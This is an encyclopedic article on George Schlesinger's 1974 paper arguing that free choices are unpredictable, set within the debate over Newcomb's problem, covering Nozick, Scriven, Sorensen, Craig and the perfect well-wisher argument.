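# Schlesinger's "The Unpredictability of Free Choices" (1974) and Newcomb's problem

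## Newcomb's problem and the debate over predicting people, 1965 to early 1974

George Schlesinger (1925–2013) was a philosopher of science and religion, and an ordained rabbi, who taught at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. His paper "The Unpredictability of Free Choices" appeared in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1974. It concerns Newcomb's problem, in which a person must decide which boxes of money to take after a highly reliable predictor has filled them. According to the summary in Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem*, Schlesinger recommends taking both boxes because voluntary choices are inherently unpredictable. In *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices* (1977), he presented this as a reductio, arguing that the story of the predictor leads to a contradiction and that we should therefore reject the assumption that the predictor has such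 skill.

When Schlesinger wrote, there was already a dispute about what the person in Newcomb's problem should do. A slightly older dispute was about whether people are predictable even in principle.

### The problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, invented the puzzle. Robert Nozick, a philosopher at Harvard, heard it in 1963 from a friend of Newcomb's and published it in 1969 in the essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

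In Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1,000 and a second, opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the choice, a predictor forecasts it. If the predictor expects one-boxing, it puts the million in the opaque box. If it expects two-boxing, or expects the chooser to toss a coin, it leaves the opaque box empty. The predictor has forecast many people's choices, including the chooser's own, and has never been wrong as far as the chooser knows. The chooser knows all these rules.

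| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick later suggested that the predictor could be a graduate student from another planet who measures the chooser's brain to test a theory of human psychology, so the prediction doesn't have to involve magic. Gardner printed that suggestion, along with the rest of Nozick's second thoughts, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, his *Scientific American* column for March 1974.

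### Two arguments that disagree

The expected-utility argument favours one-boxing. Multiply each payoff by its probability given the choice, add up, and take the option with the higher total. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, work the sum for a predictor who is right 90% of the time:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

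The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. For someone who values each extra dollar equally, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

A predictor can be "right 90% of the time" without giving one-boxers a 90% chance of the million, a point Schmidtz and Wright credit to the philosopher Isaac Levi. Suppose that, out of 100 players, the predictor expects 10 to one-box and is right about 9, and expects 90 to two-box and is right about 81. Nine out of ten forecasts of each kind are correct, yet 18 people one-boxed and only half of them found the million. The sum above uses the probability of the forecast given the choice, which can't be inferred from a good record of forecasts alone. Nozick's original essay avoids this problem because, as Craig (1987) points out in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, Nozick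 stipulated that everyone who one-boxed in the past got the million and that everyone who two-boxed got only $1,000.

The dominance argument favours two-boxing and uses no probabilities. The predictor has already acted, so the million is either in the opaque box or not. If it is, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Either way, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

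In 1969 Nozick considered and rejected a rule for when to use dominance reasoning. The rule was to use dominance when acts and states are probabilistically independent, and otherwise to use expected utility with the conditional probabilities. It has some appeal, because dominance reasoning often fails when the two aren't independent. A student who thinks "I'll either pass or fail, and either way I'd rather have spent tonight at the cinema" has made a mistake, because studying changes the odds of passing. In Newcomb's problem, the probabilities of the states (million in or million out) also differ with the act one picks, so the rule would exclude dominance there. Dominance also depends on how the table is drawn. If the columns are "predictor is right" and "predictor is wrong", neither choice dominates.

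### The disease and the career

His reason was a made-up medical case. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died of a painful hereditary disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a leaning towards scholarship. T had neither the gene nor the leaning. The man is deciding between graduate school and professional baseball. He would somewhat prefer graduate school, whether or not he is going to die young. Craig gives the case these values:

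| | S is his father | T is his father |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate school | −20 | 100 |
| Baseball | −25 | 95 |

Graduate school is better by 5 in each column, so it dominates. But choosing it is a sign that S is the father. If the sign were 90% reliable, the same arithmetic as before would give graduate school an expected value of 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 100 = −8, and baseball 0.1 × (−25) + 0.9 × 95 = 83. By this reasoning, the man should play baseball to avoid a genetic disease. Nozick called the reasoning "perfectly wild". Who the man's father is has already been settled, and choosing baseball would change only what he has reason to believe about it.

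Nozick held that probabilistic dependence between act and state isn't enough to rule out dominance reasoning. He asked whether the act influences the state or is only evidence about it, a distinction that later separated causal from evidential decision theory. Timing was not central for him. Even if the predictor made its forecast, waited for the choice, and then filled the box according to the forecast, the chooser would have no influence over the contents. He made an exception for a predictor that somehow sees the future choice itself. In that case, he thought, there is no puzzle, and one should take only the opaque box.

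Nozick noted a weakness in the disease case in a footnote. The man's preference for scholarship should be as good a sign of the gene as his final decision. He already knows what he prefers, so choosing baseball against that preference, on expected-utility grounds, gives him little reason to think he lacks the gene. A proper parallel would need a tendency that shows up only in the decision, and Nozick wasn't sure how to fill in the details. In Gardner's column, he also warned against relying on analogy alone. Whatever makes one case obvious and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who offers a parallel has to explain why the hard case is harder. Nozick thought he could do this for Newcomb's problem, and he favored two-boxing, though not very comfortably.

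### The onlooker

Nozick gave another argument for taking both boxes, and it is the one that matters most for Schlesinger. He imagined that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that a third person sitting there can see whether the million is inside. The money won't appear or vanish while the chooser deliberates, so whatever the onlooker sees, he hopes the chooser will take both boxes and get an extra $1,000. The chooser can't see in, but knows what the onlooker is hoping. Nozick asked, with some incredulity, whether anyone who knew this would really turn down the visible $1,000.

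The onlooker, who knows which column of the table is the actual one, adds no premise to the dominance argument. But he makes it harder to treat the contents of the box as unsettled until the choice is made. Schlesinger built his own argument around a figure much like him, the perfect well-wisher.

### A vote for one box, and an illusion

In *Newcomb's Paradox Revisited* (1972), Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit took the other side, urging the reader to take only the opaque box and "join the millionaire's club", a phrase quoted in *Creature and Creator*. Their paper appeared in the journal that would publish Schlesinger two years later. Craig lists Bar-Hillel and Margalit among the writers who hold that dominance reasoning applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, the rule Nozick had tried to refute with the disease case.

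They also said that a predictor this successful would be evidence against the chooser's belief that he can pick either option at will. In the passage Craig quotes, they conclude that the facts imply "there is no free choice", that the illusion of it persists, and that one has to act as if it were real. This makes it odd to urge someone to one-box, because if the choice isn't free, it is unclear what the urging amounts to beyond another cause of what he will do. Still, their conclusion clearly states one way to resolve the conflict, which is to accept the predictor and give up free choice. Schlesinger instead rejected the predictor in order to keep free choice.

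### The letters to *Scientific American*

Martin Gardner, who wrote the magazine's mathematical games column, presented the problem to a general readership in July 1973. Readers sent in more than 650 pages of letters. Gardner passed them to Nozick, whose analysis filled most of the March 1974 column. He sorted the first 148 letters from people who had tried to resolve the paradox:

| Position | Letters |
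|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 89 |
| Take both boxes | 37 |
| The conditions are impossible or inconsistent | 13 |
| Cheat in some way | 5 |
| The predictor cannot exist, because assuming it does leads to a contradiction | 4 |

People who write to a magazine about a puzzle are not a representative sample, and Nozick's earlier impression had been of a nearly even split. Many one-boxers objected that the predictor would have foreseen the two-boxers' clever argument and left the box empty. Nozick thought this missed the point. The two-boxer expects to get only $1,000, so he isn't trying to outwit the predictor. He still thinks taking both boxes is right because, on his view, choosing differently could not have won him the million. William Bamberger, an economist, gave one of the few explanations from the two-box side of where one-boxers go wrong. He said they compare the average winnings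 of two groups of people when they should compare the two payoffs open to one individual.

Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist, questioned the dominance argument's premise that the box either definitely holds the million or definitely doesn't. He suggested that this may be false, much as it is false in quantum mechanics that an electron went through one slit or the other. Nozick replied by using the onlooker example again. He argued that, on Kalelkar's view, it should make a large difference if somebody has been staring into the back of the box for a week, and it doesn't seem to make any.

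The four readers who found a contradiction in the predictor's existence had already reached the conclusion that Schlesinger would defend. Among the 13 who thought the set-up impossible or inconsistent, some argued from physics that the predictor would have to know about every light signal that would reach the chooser's eyes in time to affect the choice. Others argued that the problem assumes a free choice, which near-certain prediction rules out.

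Nozick found the appeal to free will hard to defend, since the person's choices seem to be exactly what the predictor forecasts. He also argued that predictability and determinism, the view that earlier causes fix every event, do not imply each other, though the letter writers had conflated them. An uncaused decision might be predictable because it caused the earlier prediction, backward in time, or because the predictor could see the future. Exact laws could also fix every event but be non-recursive, meaning that no step-by-step calculation would yield the result. So a proof that some choices are unpredictable would not refute determinism, and a working predictor would not show that anyone's choices had causes.

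### Can a person make himself unpredictable?

Michael Scriven, a philosopher of science, had argued for a gap of this kind some years before Newcomb's problem reached print. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, began from forecasts that defeat themselves once people hear them. The usual remedy is to keep the forecast secret. Scriven imagined someone for whom secrecy is no obstacle, because he can work out the forecast himself. This person, the "avoider" in later discussion, meets three conditions:

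- He chooses rationally among two or more alternatives, any of which he could carry out.
- He wants to prove the predictor wrong, and wants it enough that the value of surprise exceeds the gap between his best and worst alternatives.
- He knows exactly what information the predictor has, and can calculate in time whatever follows from it about his own choice.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that the avoider will do A. The avoider works this out and does something else. So the information either implied something false or implied no specific choice, and the predictor can't rationally predict him from it. If the predictor expects defiance and reverses the forecast, the avoider works out the reversed forecast and defies that too. A bystander can safely say "he won't do A", but this is barely informative when there are many alternatives. If there are only two, it is a full prediction,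 and it is reliable unless the avoider also knows the bystander's information and cares more about fooling the bystander than the predictor.

Scriven used an experiment to answer the complaint that a fully informed predictor would leave the avoider no power to defy the prediction. Somebody guesses aloud whether the avoider will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. An omniscient psychologist would also have to say left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching that forecast. After ten rounds the avoider has defied every guess, and the chance that none of them matched the psychologist's forecast is 1 in 1,024. Scriven concluded that nobody can predict the avoider's choice, or that of a suitably programmed computer. He did not infer that determinism is false, since the choice may have causes and others may explain it in full afterwards.

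In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found an unstated premise in Scriven's argument that someone trying to avoid being predicted can be unpredictable in principle. For that to be true, the predictor can't fail merely for lack of computing power, so the predictor must be able to finish calculating. The avoider must be able to finish too, or he won't know which prediction to defy. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven took for granted that there were amounts that would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson called this the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to believe it.

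Scriven's argument needs the premise that the predictor and the avoider could both finish their calculations when set against each other. The premise is easy to miss because, in ordinary language, it sounds much like two harmless claims: that for any avoider there could be a predictor with enough capacity to finish, and that for any predictor there could be an avoider with enough. Without the premise, whoever has enough computing power wins. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction succeeds, and if the predictor can't finish, it has to guess.

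Lewis and Richardson thought Scriven could not just let the avoider calculate for as long as he likes. If the avoider can have unlimited time, so can the predictor. Then if either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So the premise is false only if neither ever finishes, and they refused to grant that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

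They described Scriven's proof as a reductio of his own hidden premise. They blamed that premise mainly because it led to his conclusion, a reason that wouldn't persuade anyone who already found the conclusion plausible. Still, Scriven needed the premise and had given no argument for it. Any reductio, including Schlesinger's, faces the same difficulty, because a contradiction shows that some assumption is false but not which one.

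Neither result settles whether Newcomb's predictor could exist, because Newcomb's chooser is not an avoider. He doesn't know what the predictor knows about him, and the payoffs give him no general reason to defy the prediction. Proving the predictor wrong earns him an extra $1,000 if it expected one-boxing, but costs him $1,000 if it expected two-boxing.

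## Schlesinger's 1974 argument, step by step

Schlesinger's case against the predictor doesn't depend on a chooser who wants to prove the predictor wrong. It depends on a friend who can see into the opaque box, much like Nozick's onlooker. Sorensen (1982), in *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox*, reports the reasoning, which comes to this:

1. A perfect well-wisher sees into the opaque box.
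2. If the million is there, he would advise taking both boxes, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the box is empty, he would also advise taking both, for $1,000 instead of nothing.
3. By definition, a perfect well-wisher always advises what is in the chooser's best interests.
4. So two-boxing is in the chooser's best interests.
5. If the predictor is reliable, the expected-utility argument is also sound, and the chooser should take only the opaque box.
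6. A rational chooser would then both take and not take the two boxes, which is impossible. So no predictor of this choice is reliable.

Sorensen explicitly attributes the well-wisher to the 1974 paper. He also attributes the attack on the predictor to Schlesinger, but doesn't name a paper for it. The attack does match the 1974 paper's title, and Schlesinger's 1977 chapter defends it with the same kind of reductio.

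The well-wisher doesn't have to say anything. In Sorensen's telling, he gives his advice "in his heart". The advice would be the same whatever he saw, so the chooser would learn nothing about the box from hearing it and can follow it without peeking.

Craig reports a shorter contradiction that Schlesinger found in one-boxing. If one-boxing is right, following the well-wisher's advice isn't in the chooser's best interests. But the well-wisher always advises what is in the chooser's best interests, so the one-boxer has to say that it isn't in the chooser's best interests to do what is in his best interests. Craig also reports an argument for two-boxing that appeals to what the predictor knows. The predictor sealed the opaque box and knows what is in it. If asked whether the chooser would lose anything by taking both boxes, the predictor would have to say no. It might add that taking both "is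 not open" to this chooser, but it would still agree that he would be better off if he did.

This shorter contradiction counts only against one-boxing, so a two-boxer can accept it and still hold that the predictor is possible. David Lewis, co-author of the reply to Scriven, did so. According to Craig, Lewis would take both boxes even knowing that he would get only $1,000. Schlesinger could conclude that the predictor is impossible only because he also thought the expected-utility argument valid. Someone who rejects that argument can agree with him that one should take both boxes, but has no reason to agree that free choices are unpredictable.

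### Why he did not rely on dominance

The well-wisher's two comparisons are the same as those in the dominance argument. But Sorensen presents the appeal to the well-wisher as a separate argument for two-boxing, in light of the objection that dominance reasoning fails when the probability of the states depends on the act.

The well-wisher helps because he has looked in the box. For him the probability that it holds the million is either 1 or 0, and the choice can't change it, so he only has to compare two sums of money and pick the larger. The chooser then relies on his advice and doesn't have to apply the dominance principle himself.

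It is less clear that the chooser is entitled to rely on the well-wisher's advice. Suppose the student who reasoned his way to the cinema had a friend who had seen tomorrow's exam mark. The friend might tell him to go whether the mark was a pass or a fail, but the student would still be foolish to skip studying, because the mark depends on whether he studies. So the fact that an informed friend would give the same advice whatever he saw is a good reason to follow it only if what he sees doesn't depend on what one does. The contents of the opaque box don't depend causally on the choice, but they are correlated with it. The dispute about dominance was over whether correlation without causal influence matters, and the well-wisher argument doesn't settle that.

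Schlesinger might answer that a *perfect* well-wisher would never send the student to the cinema, since that would be bad advice. This is true, but it weakens the argument. The definition guarantees that the well-wisher's advice is good for the chooser, but not that he advises two-boxing. That claim comes from comparing the sums of money while holding the contents of the box fixed, and a one-boxer can dispute it without contradicting the definition.

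### From an infallible predictor to a barely reliable one

So far the predictor has been infallible or close to it. Sorensen reports that Schlesinger also ruled out avoiding the contradiction by making the predictor a little less reliable, though Sorensen doesn't say in which paper. If the predictor has any success at all, one-boxing raises the probability that the money is there, and however small the rise, a large enough prize makes one-boxing the better bet.

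Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the chooser makes, and let M be the prize in the opaque box.

- One-boxing has an expected payoff of pM.
- Two-boxing has an expected payoff of (1 − p)(M + $1,000) + p × $1,000, which simplifies to (1 − p)M + $1,000.

One-boxing comes out ahead when (2p − 1)M is more than $1,000. With the usual prize of $1,000,000, this gives the threshold of p = 0.5005. A less accurate predictor just needs a bigger prize:

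| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1,250 |
| 0.6 | $5,000 |
| 0.51 | $50,000 |
| 0.5005 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.5001 | $5,000,000 |
| 0.500001 | $500,000,000 |

The well-wisher gives the same advice in every row, because two-boxing always adds $1,000 to whatever is in the opaque box. So if the argument rules out an infallible predictor, it rules out any predictor that does better than chance. It also rules out one that does reliably worse than chance, because someone could reverse its forecasts and use them to fill the box.

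These calculations assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to the chooser. A chooser need not value $500,000,000 five hundred times as much as $1,000,000, so raising the prize may not be enough. One can instead reduce the amount in the transparent box. If it holds $100 and the opaque box may hold $1,000,000, an accuracy of 0.5001 is enough, since 0.0002 × $1,000,000 is $200, more than the $100 given up. The well-wisher would still advise taking the extra $100.

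A good overall record isn't enough to cause the conflict, for much the reason Levi gave. A forecaster who always said "one box" would have correctly predicted the choices of about 71% of the letter writers in Gardner's column who picked a side, but the million would be there for every player, so both arguments would favour two-boxing. The conflict depends on the gap, g, between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when gM is more than $1,000, where M is the prize in the opaque box. For a predictor with the same accuracy p for both kinds of chooser, g is 2p − 1. Schlesinger has to deny that g is ever above zero, meaning that no forecast can be even slightly correlated with the choice.

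That denial has to cover even weak statistical evidence about how people will choose. In a survey of philosophers by Bourget and Chalmers, summarised in Creature and Creator, theists were somewhat more likely than others to choose one box. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a predictor using such information puts the million in the box for 51% of one-boxers and 50% of two-boxers. With $1,000 in the other box, that one-point gap brings back the conflict for any prize above $100,000.

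One reply to this example is that a chooser who knows he is a theist, and knows that the predictor goes by nothing else, can already work out what is in the box. His choice then gives him no further evidence about it, and the expected-utility argument favours two-boxing after all. But this reply works only when the chooser knows as much about himself as the predictor does. If the predictor goes by a personality test whose results the chooser has never seen, his choice may be evidence about the result, and the expected-utility argument may again favour one-boxing. It seems quite possible that such a test would do slightly better than chance. An argument that rules this out without any study of people probably has a false premise.

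### Which choices the conclusion covers

The 1974 title refers to free choices in general, while the 1977 chapter is called "The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices". The narrower wording fits the argument better. The argument doesn't rule out a friend predicting that you will order coffee, because no money depends on the friend's prediction. You could be given a Newcomb choice if a predictor hid $1 million in an envelope when it expected you to order tea, and you were paid $1,000 to order coffee. But you would then be choosing mainly for the money, and the contradiction would show at most that nobody can predict your order under those conditions. The choice must also be deliberate, since Nozick's rules discourage tossing a coin.

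The chooser also needs some reason to trust the predictor. If a skilled predictor works in secret and the chooser takes it for a fraud, he has no grounds for thinking that one-boxing makes the million more likely. The expected-utility argument then doesn't favour one-boxing for him, so it doesn't conflict with the argument for two-boxing. Schlesinger's argument therefore shows at most that no chooser could have good reason to believe in a reliable predictor of his choice. To conclude that no such predictor exists, one must also assume, plausibly, that choosers could learn of its record if it did exist.

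None of this implies that choices are uncaused. Philosophers had argued separately that they are, and Sorensen discusses several of these philosophers and their critics. Carl Ginet argued in 1962 that nobody can know his own decision before making it. He concluded that decisions have no causes, because otherwise a person could know his decision in advance by reasoning from its causes. Andrew Oldenquist replied in 1964 that a person couldn't complete this reasoning even if his decisions did have causes. His prediction might itself affect what he decides, so he would have to check that it didn't, then check that the checking didn't, and so on without end. David Gauthier, who used much the same argument, added that it allows someone else to predict the decision, provided that the person deciding doesn't know the relevant causes.

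Schlesinger's conclusion rules out the possibility that Gauthier left open, since it implies that even an outsider who keeps its forecast secret, like Newcomb's predictor, can't succeed. Schlesinger can still allow that the choice has causes, as long as nobody can use them to forecast it. This is easy to accept if one denies only infallible prediction, because the causes might be too many or too hard to calculate. It is much harder to accept if one denies even slightly reliable prediction. If earlier events cause a choice, one would expect some observable sign that makes it a little more likely, and Schlesinger would need causes that leave no such sign.

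Schlesinger's argument also differs from Scriven's because the chooser calculates only his own payoffs and doesn't try to work out the forecast. Lewis and Richardson's objection about unfinished calculations therefore doesn't apply. But Schlesinger needs claims about what the chooser *ought* to do, while Scriven needed only facts about what the avoider wants and can do.

### Does conflicting advice make the story impossible?

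In 1977 Schlesinger considered which element of the contradictory story to reject. It is surely possible to put two boxes in front of someone. He thought the most likely candidate was the predictor's near-infallibility, because nobody observes it directly and people only infer it from past successes. So he could accept that the predictor had always been right and deny only that this showed any skill. He would then have to attribute the record to remarkable luck, since someone guessing at even odds has about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being right twenty times in a row.

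But his list of candidates is too short. The contradiction follows from the story together with two principles of choice. One is that the chooser should do what the well-wisher would advise after looking into the box. The other is that he should maximise expected payoff, using the probability of each state given each act. If either principle is false, the contradiction disappears, and with it the reason to reject the predictor. Nozick saw the puzzle this way, writing in Gardner's column that both arguments are powerful and that the problem "is to explain why one is defective". Sorensen, who took both boxes but didn't accept Schlesinger's argument, likewise thought that such a clash should make one suspicious of both sides.

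Nozick's disease case shows the problem with concluding that the story is impossible. A well-wisher who knew which man was the father would advise graduate school either way, but baseball comes out ahead in the expected-utility calculation. If both principles are sound, a rational man would both go to graduate school and not go. By Schlesinger's reasoning, we should conclude that no gene could cause both the disease and a leaning towards scholarship. But nobody can settle a question in genetics that way, so the sensible conclusion is that one of the principles doesn't apply.

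Schlesinger could use the weakness Nozick admitted in his footnote to reply that the expected-utility argument doesn't really favour baseball once the man takes his own preference into account. But he would then be conceding that such a calculation can look right and be mistaken. Before concluding that the predictor is impossible, we can fairly ask whether the calculation for one-boxing is also mistaken.

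Perhaps the two principles don't contradict each other, because "best interests" can mean either what would in fact leave the chooser richest or what is reasonable for him to do given what he knows. Suppose a white envelope holds $900, and either a red or a blue envelope holds $1,000 while the other is empty. A friend who could see inside would never advise taking the white one. But someone who can't see inside should take it, since each of the others is worth only $500 on average. The friend's advice and the expected-utility calculation disagree, but nobody would infer that the envelopes are impossible. Stephen Weiss, one of the letter writers in Gardner's column, similarly tried to reconcile the two sides of Newcomb's problem by suggesting that following one argument maximises expectation and following the other maximises correct decision. Nozick objected that this doesn't explain why the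 correct decision isn't the one that maximises expectation.

The objection has some force, because Schlesinger's chooser knows which option the well-wisher would recommend, unlike the person with the envelopes. He therefore can't claim that he would follow the advice if he knew it. The envelope example shows that a clash can be harmless, but not that the clash in Schlesinger's case is.

One can also check the story for consistency without assuming any principle of choice. Suppose that half the players have always taken one box and the other half have always taken both, each after careful thought, and that the predictor has read their records. As long as the players keep to their habits, it will be right every time. *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* (Schmidt, 1998) describes a physically plausible predictor that is infallible. If descriptions like these are consistent, the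 contradiction must come from what Schlesinger adds about how people ought to choose.

The story might still be defective for some other reason. Maitzen and Wilson, for instance, argue that the problem contains a regress that makes it impossible to understand, and so impossible to solve. Their objection is to the description of the problem, so it doesn't require the two principles of choice to be sound. Schlesinger's argument does require this, and his best defence is that both principles seem more secure than anyone's belief in a nearly infallible predictor. That defence is reasonable if the predictor has never been wrong about anyone, but much less convincing if it is right 51% of the time, since few people are as sure of a principle of choice as they are that human behaviour is slightly predictable.

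## Replies and Schlesinger's later versions, 1975 to 1987

James Cargile's "Newcomb's Paradox" appeared in 1975 in the journal that had published Schlesinger's paper. Craig reports that Cargile agreed with Bar-Hillel and Margalit that dominance reasoning requires the states to be independent of the acts. This requirement alone doesn't answer Schlesinger, because he had introduced the well-wisher to avoid relying on dominance.

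Cargile's view of freedom bears on Schlesinger more directly. He wrote that the player is free and "just cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice". If so, Schlesinger didn't have to reject the predictor to keep free choice. But "seen" suits a predictor that somehow perceives the future choice much better than one that forecasts it from a personality test, and Nozick had already agreed that one should take only the opaque box if the predictor perceives the choice. Cargile also doubted the game itself and, according to Schmidt, rejected it as "incredible".

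Benditt and Ross published another reply in 1976, and Schlesinger answered them. *A Solution to the Predictor Paradox* (1976), first read at a conference in Calgary in November 1975, recommends simply taking both boxes and cites Schlesinger's solution as a different one. In a footnote, the author imagines that the opaque box holds a certificate guaranteeing either eternal happiness or eternal damnation, while the other box still holds $1,000, and wonders whether anyone would have "the courage to be rational" and take both. Schlesinger's well-wisher would still advise picking up the $1,000. If even a convinced two-boxer might not follow that advice, it is hard to treat the principle behind it as secure enough to rule out a predictor.

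### The invincible player

In December 1976 Schlesinger published a new argument in "Perfect Diagnosticians and Incompetent Predictors", replacing the adviser with a player. In Sorensen's summary, the "invincible player" may look into the opaque box before he chooses, and he takes both boxes whatever he sees, since he gains the extra $1,000 either way. An ordinary player can't look, but he can copy this strategy because it doesn't depend on looking.

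This version no longer needs a definition of a perfect well-wisher or a claim about anybody's best interests. But the player is invincible only in the sense that he could not have won more from the boxes in front of him. Sorensen points out that if he always takes both boxes, an infallible predictor will always leave his opaque box empty. He and everyone who copies him then win $1,000 a game, while players who take one box without looking win $1,000,000.

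Schlesinger could let the invincible player look into boxes that the predictor had filled for somebody else. He would then sometimes find the million and get $1,001,000. But in that game his choice is no evidence about what is in the box, because the forecast wasn't about him, whereas an ordinary player's choice is evidence about his own box. Copying the invincible player's moves therefore doesn't put the ordinary player in his position, and a one-boxer can say that this is why those moves suit only the invincible player.

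Robert Grandy's "What the Well-Wisher Didn't Know" followed in the same journal in 1977. Craig cites it for the point that it doesn't matter whether the prediction comes before the choice, a point close to Nozick's own about timing. Schlesinger can accept this, because if the predictor filled the box only after the choice, the well-wisher could read the forecast instead and would give the same advice.

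### Can a long record count for nothing?

Schlesinger made a stronger claim about evidence in his 1977 book, *Religion and Scientific Method*. In the chapter on "some human choices", he says the next chapter will show that no evidence could ever establish the predictor's skill.

This goes beyond saying that a good record might be luck, since luck normally becomes less plausible as a record grows. Each correct forecast doubles the odds that the predictor is perfect rather than guessing with a 50% chance of being right. Someone who started at a billion to one against a perfect predictor would reach about even odds after 30 correct forecasts, and about 1,100 to 1 in favour after 40. Only someone who initially gave a perfect predictor zero probability could ignore the record however long it became.

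Schlesinger could take that position if his reductio were a proof, because no evidence can support a contradiction. But he would then have to be completely certain of both principles of choice. Anyone who allows any chance that one of them is false, and that a skilled predictor is therefore possible, has to let a long enough record of correct predictions change his mind.

Nozick's original essay describes a bet that tests how seriously someone takes the luck explanation. Nozick said that a bystander could reasonably give high odds that a chooser who takes both boxes will get only $1,000, and that even the chooser ought to offer that bet if the payout were delayed. Someone who attributes the predictor's record to luck must think the next forecast has an even chance of being wrong, so he should be eager to bet against the bystander, but few people would be after forty correct forecasts.

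Trickery could also explain the record, since a conjuror who emptied the box after hearing the choice would never be wrong either. Schlesinger's claim allows for this, because he denies only that evidence could establish skill at *prediction*. But witnesses could watch the sealed box, and if they ruled out tricks, luck would again be the only explanation open to him.

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, also doubted the game, but his doubt was about how the predictor could work. According to Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, he argued that any conceivable explanation of the predictor's reliability makes the problem incoherent. One such explanation is backward causation, in which the choice causes the earlier prediction and so determines whether the predictor fills the box. Mackie agreed that this would justify taking one box, but he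 called it an "extravagant" assumption. Like Maitzen and Wilson's own objection, his doesn't depend on the two principles of choice. But a description of a workable predictor would refute it, and Schmidt later tried to provide one.

### Sorensen's argument against one-boxing

Sorensen's own treatment of Newcomb's problem uses the idea of an "epistemic blindspot", roughly a consistent proposition that certain people can't know at certain times. An example is "There will be a test tomorrow, but the students don't know that there will be". This may be true, and the teacher may know it, but the students can't, because their knowing the first half would make the second half false.

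The invincible player also has a blindspot. Since he takes both boxes whenever he knows the million is there, he can't know both that the predictor is infallible and that the opaque box holds the million, even though both could be true. Schlesinger thought the problem with the predictor was a contradiction, but the problem here is only a limit on what the player can know.

Sorensen then used the player to build a different reductio, aimed at one-boxing. It concerns an ideal chooser, and has four premises:

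1. If the chooser knows at any time before acting that the million is in the opaque box, he must finally decide to take both.
2. He knows that if he finally decides to take only the opaque box, the million is there.
3. An ideal chooser must finally decide to take only the opaque box. This is the one-boxer's own position.
4. If someone finally decides on an act because he has better grounds for it than for any other, it is possible for him to know his decision before he acts.

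By premises 3 and 4, the chooser could know, before acting, that he has finally decided to take one box. By premise 2, he could then know that the million is there. By premise 1, he would take both. So it is possible for him to take both, which contradicts premise 3. A one-boxer can avoid the contradiction only if the chooser's final decision is a blindspot for him until he acts. Sorensen thought that a sound solution to a decision problem can't require this, since the person facing the problem must be able to know that the solution is sound.

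Premise 4 is weaker than the claim that people always know their final decisions before acting. Sorensen rejected that claim because of another puzzle, in which a chooser must take either a blue box or a brown box. A highly successful predictor has put a million dollars in whichever box it expected him not to take. The chooser can't know his final decision in advance, though someone else could, because knowing it would give him a reason to switch, and then it wouldn't have been final. Sorensen therefore restricted the premise to decisions made on better grounds, because this chooser has no better grounds for one colour than for the other. He also required only that it be *possible* for the chooser to know, since an ideal chooser might not know that he is ideal.

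The one-boxer can deny premise 1. The premise is plausible for the invincible player, who has looked into the box, but the chooser in Sorensen's argument hasn't looked. His only reason for believing that the million is there is his decision to take one box, and he loses that reason if he changes his mind. He is like someone who decides to go home early, infers that his family will be pleased, and concludes that he may as well stay out late. A two-boxer will object that going home causes the family's pleasure, whereas taking one box doesn't cause the million to be there. That is true, but the objection returns to the dispute over whether only causes matter, which the reductio was supposed to settle.

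Premise 2 is also too strong unless the predictor is close to infallible. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, someone who has decided on one box doesn't *know* that the million is there. He has a 60% chance of it, which is still enough for the expected-utility argument to favour one-boxing. So Sorensen's argument doesn't apply to the mediocre predictors that Schlesinger also wanted to rule out.

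Sorensen noted that refuting the one-boxer doesn't vindicate the two-boxer, because Newcomb's problem, like the one with the blue and brown boxes, might have no uniquely rational choice. He favoured two-boxing anyway. His main reservation about the dominance argument had been that there was also an argument for one-boxing, which he thought he had now refuted.

### The predictor's admission and Craig's reply

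In his notes, Craig attributes to Schlesinger's *Aspects of Time* (1980) both the argument about what the predictor itself would have to admit and the conclusion that an infallible and omniscient predictor cannot exist. That conclusion would count against the view that God foreknows free choices, which is why Craig took up the subject in 1987.

Craig accepted reductio as a method. Dennis Ahern had concluded in 1979 that divine foreknowledge leads to incompatible claims about freedom, and had left this as an unresolved paradox. Craig replied that if Ahern was right, he should reject such foreknowledge, as Schlesinger did. But Craig denied that there was a contradiction, because he thought Schlesinger had made an assumption about what would have happened if the chooser had acted differently.

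Suppose the chooser takes only the opaque box and wins the million. What would he have won by taking both? The answer depends on whether one keeps the contents of the box the same or keeps the predictor right:

| What happened | What would have happened | Winnings if the contents stay the same | Winnings if the predictor stays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| He took one box and won $1,000,000 | He takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
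| He took both and won $1,000 | He takes one | $0 | $1,000,000 |

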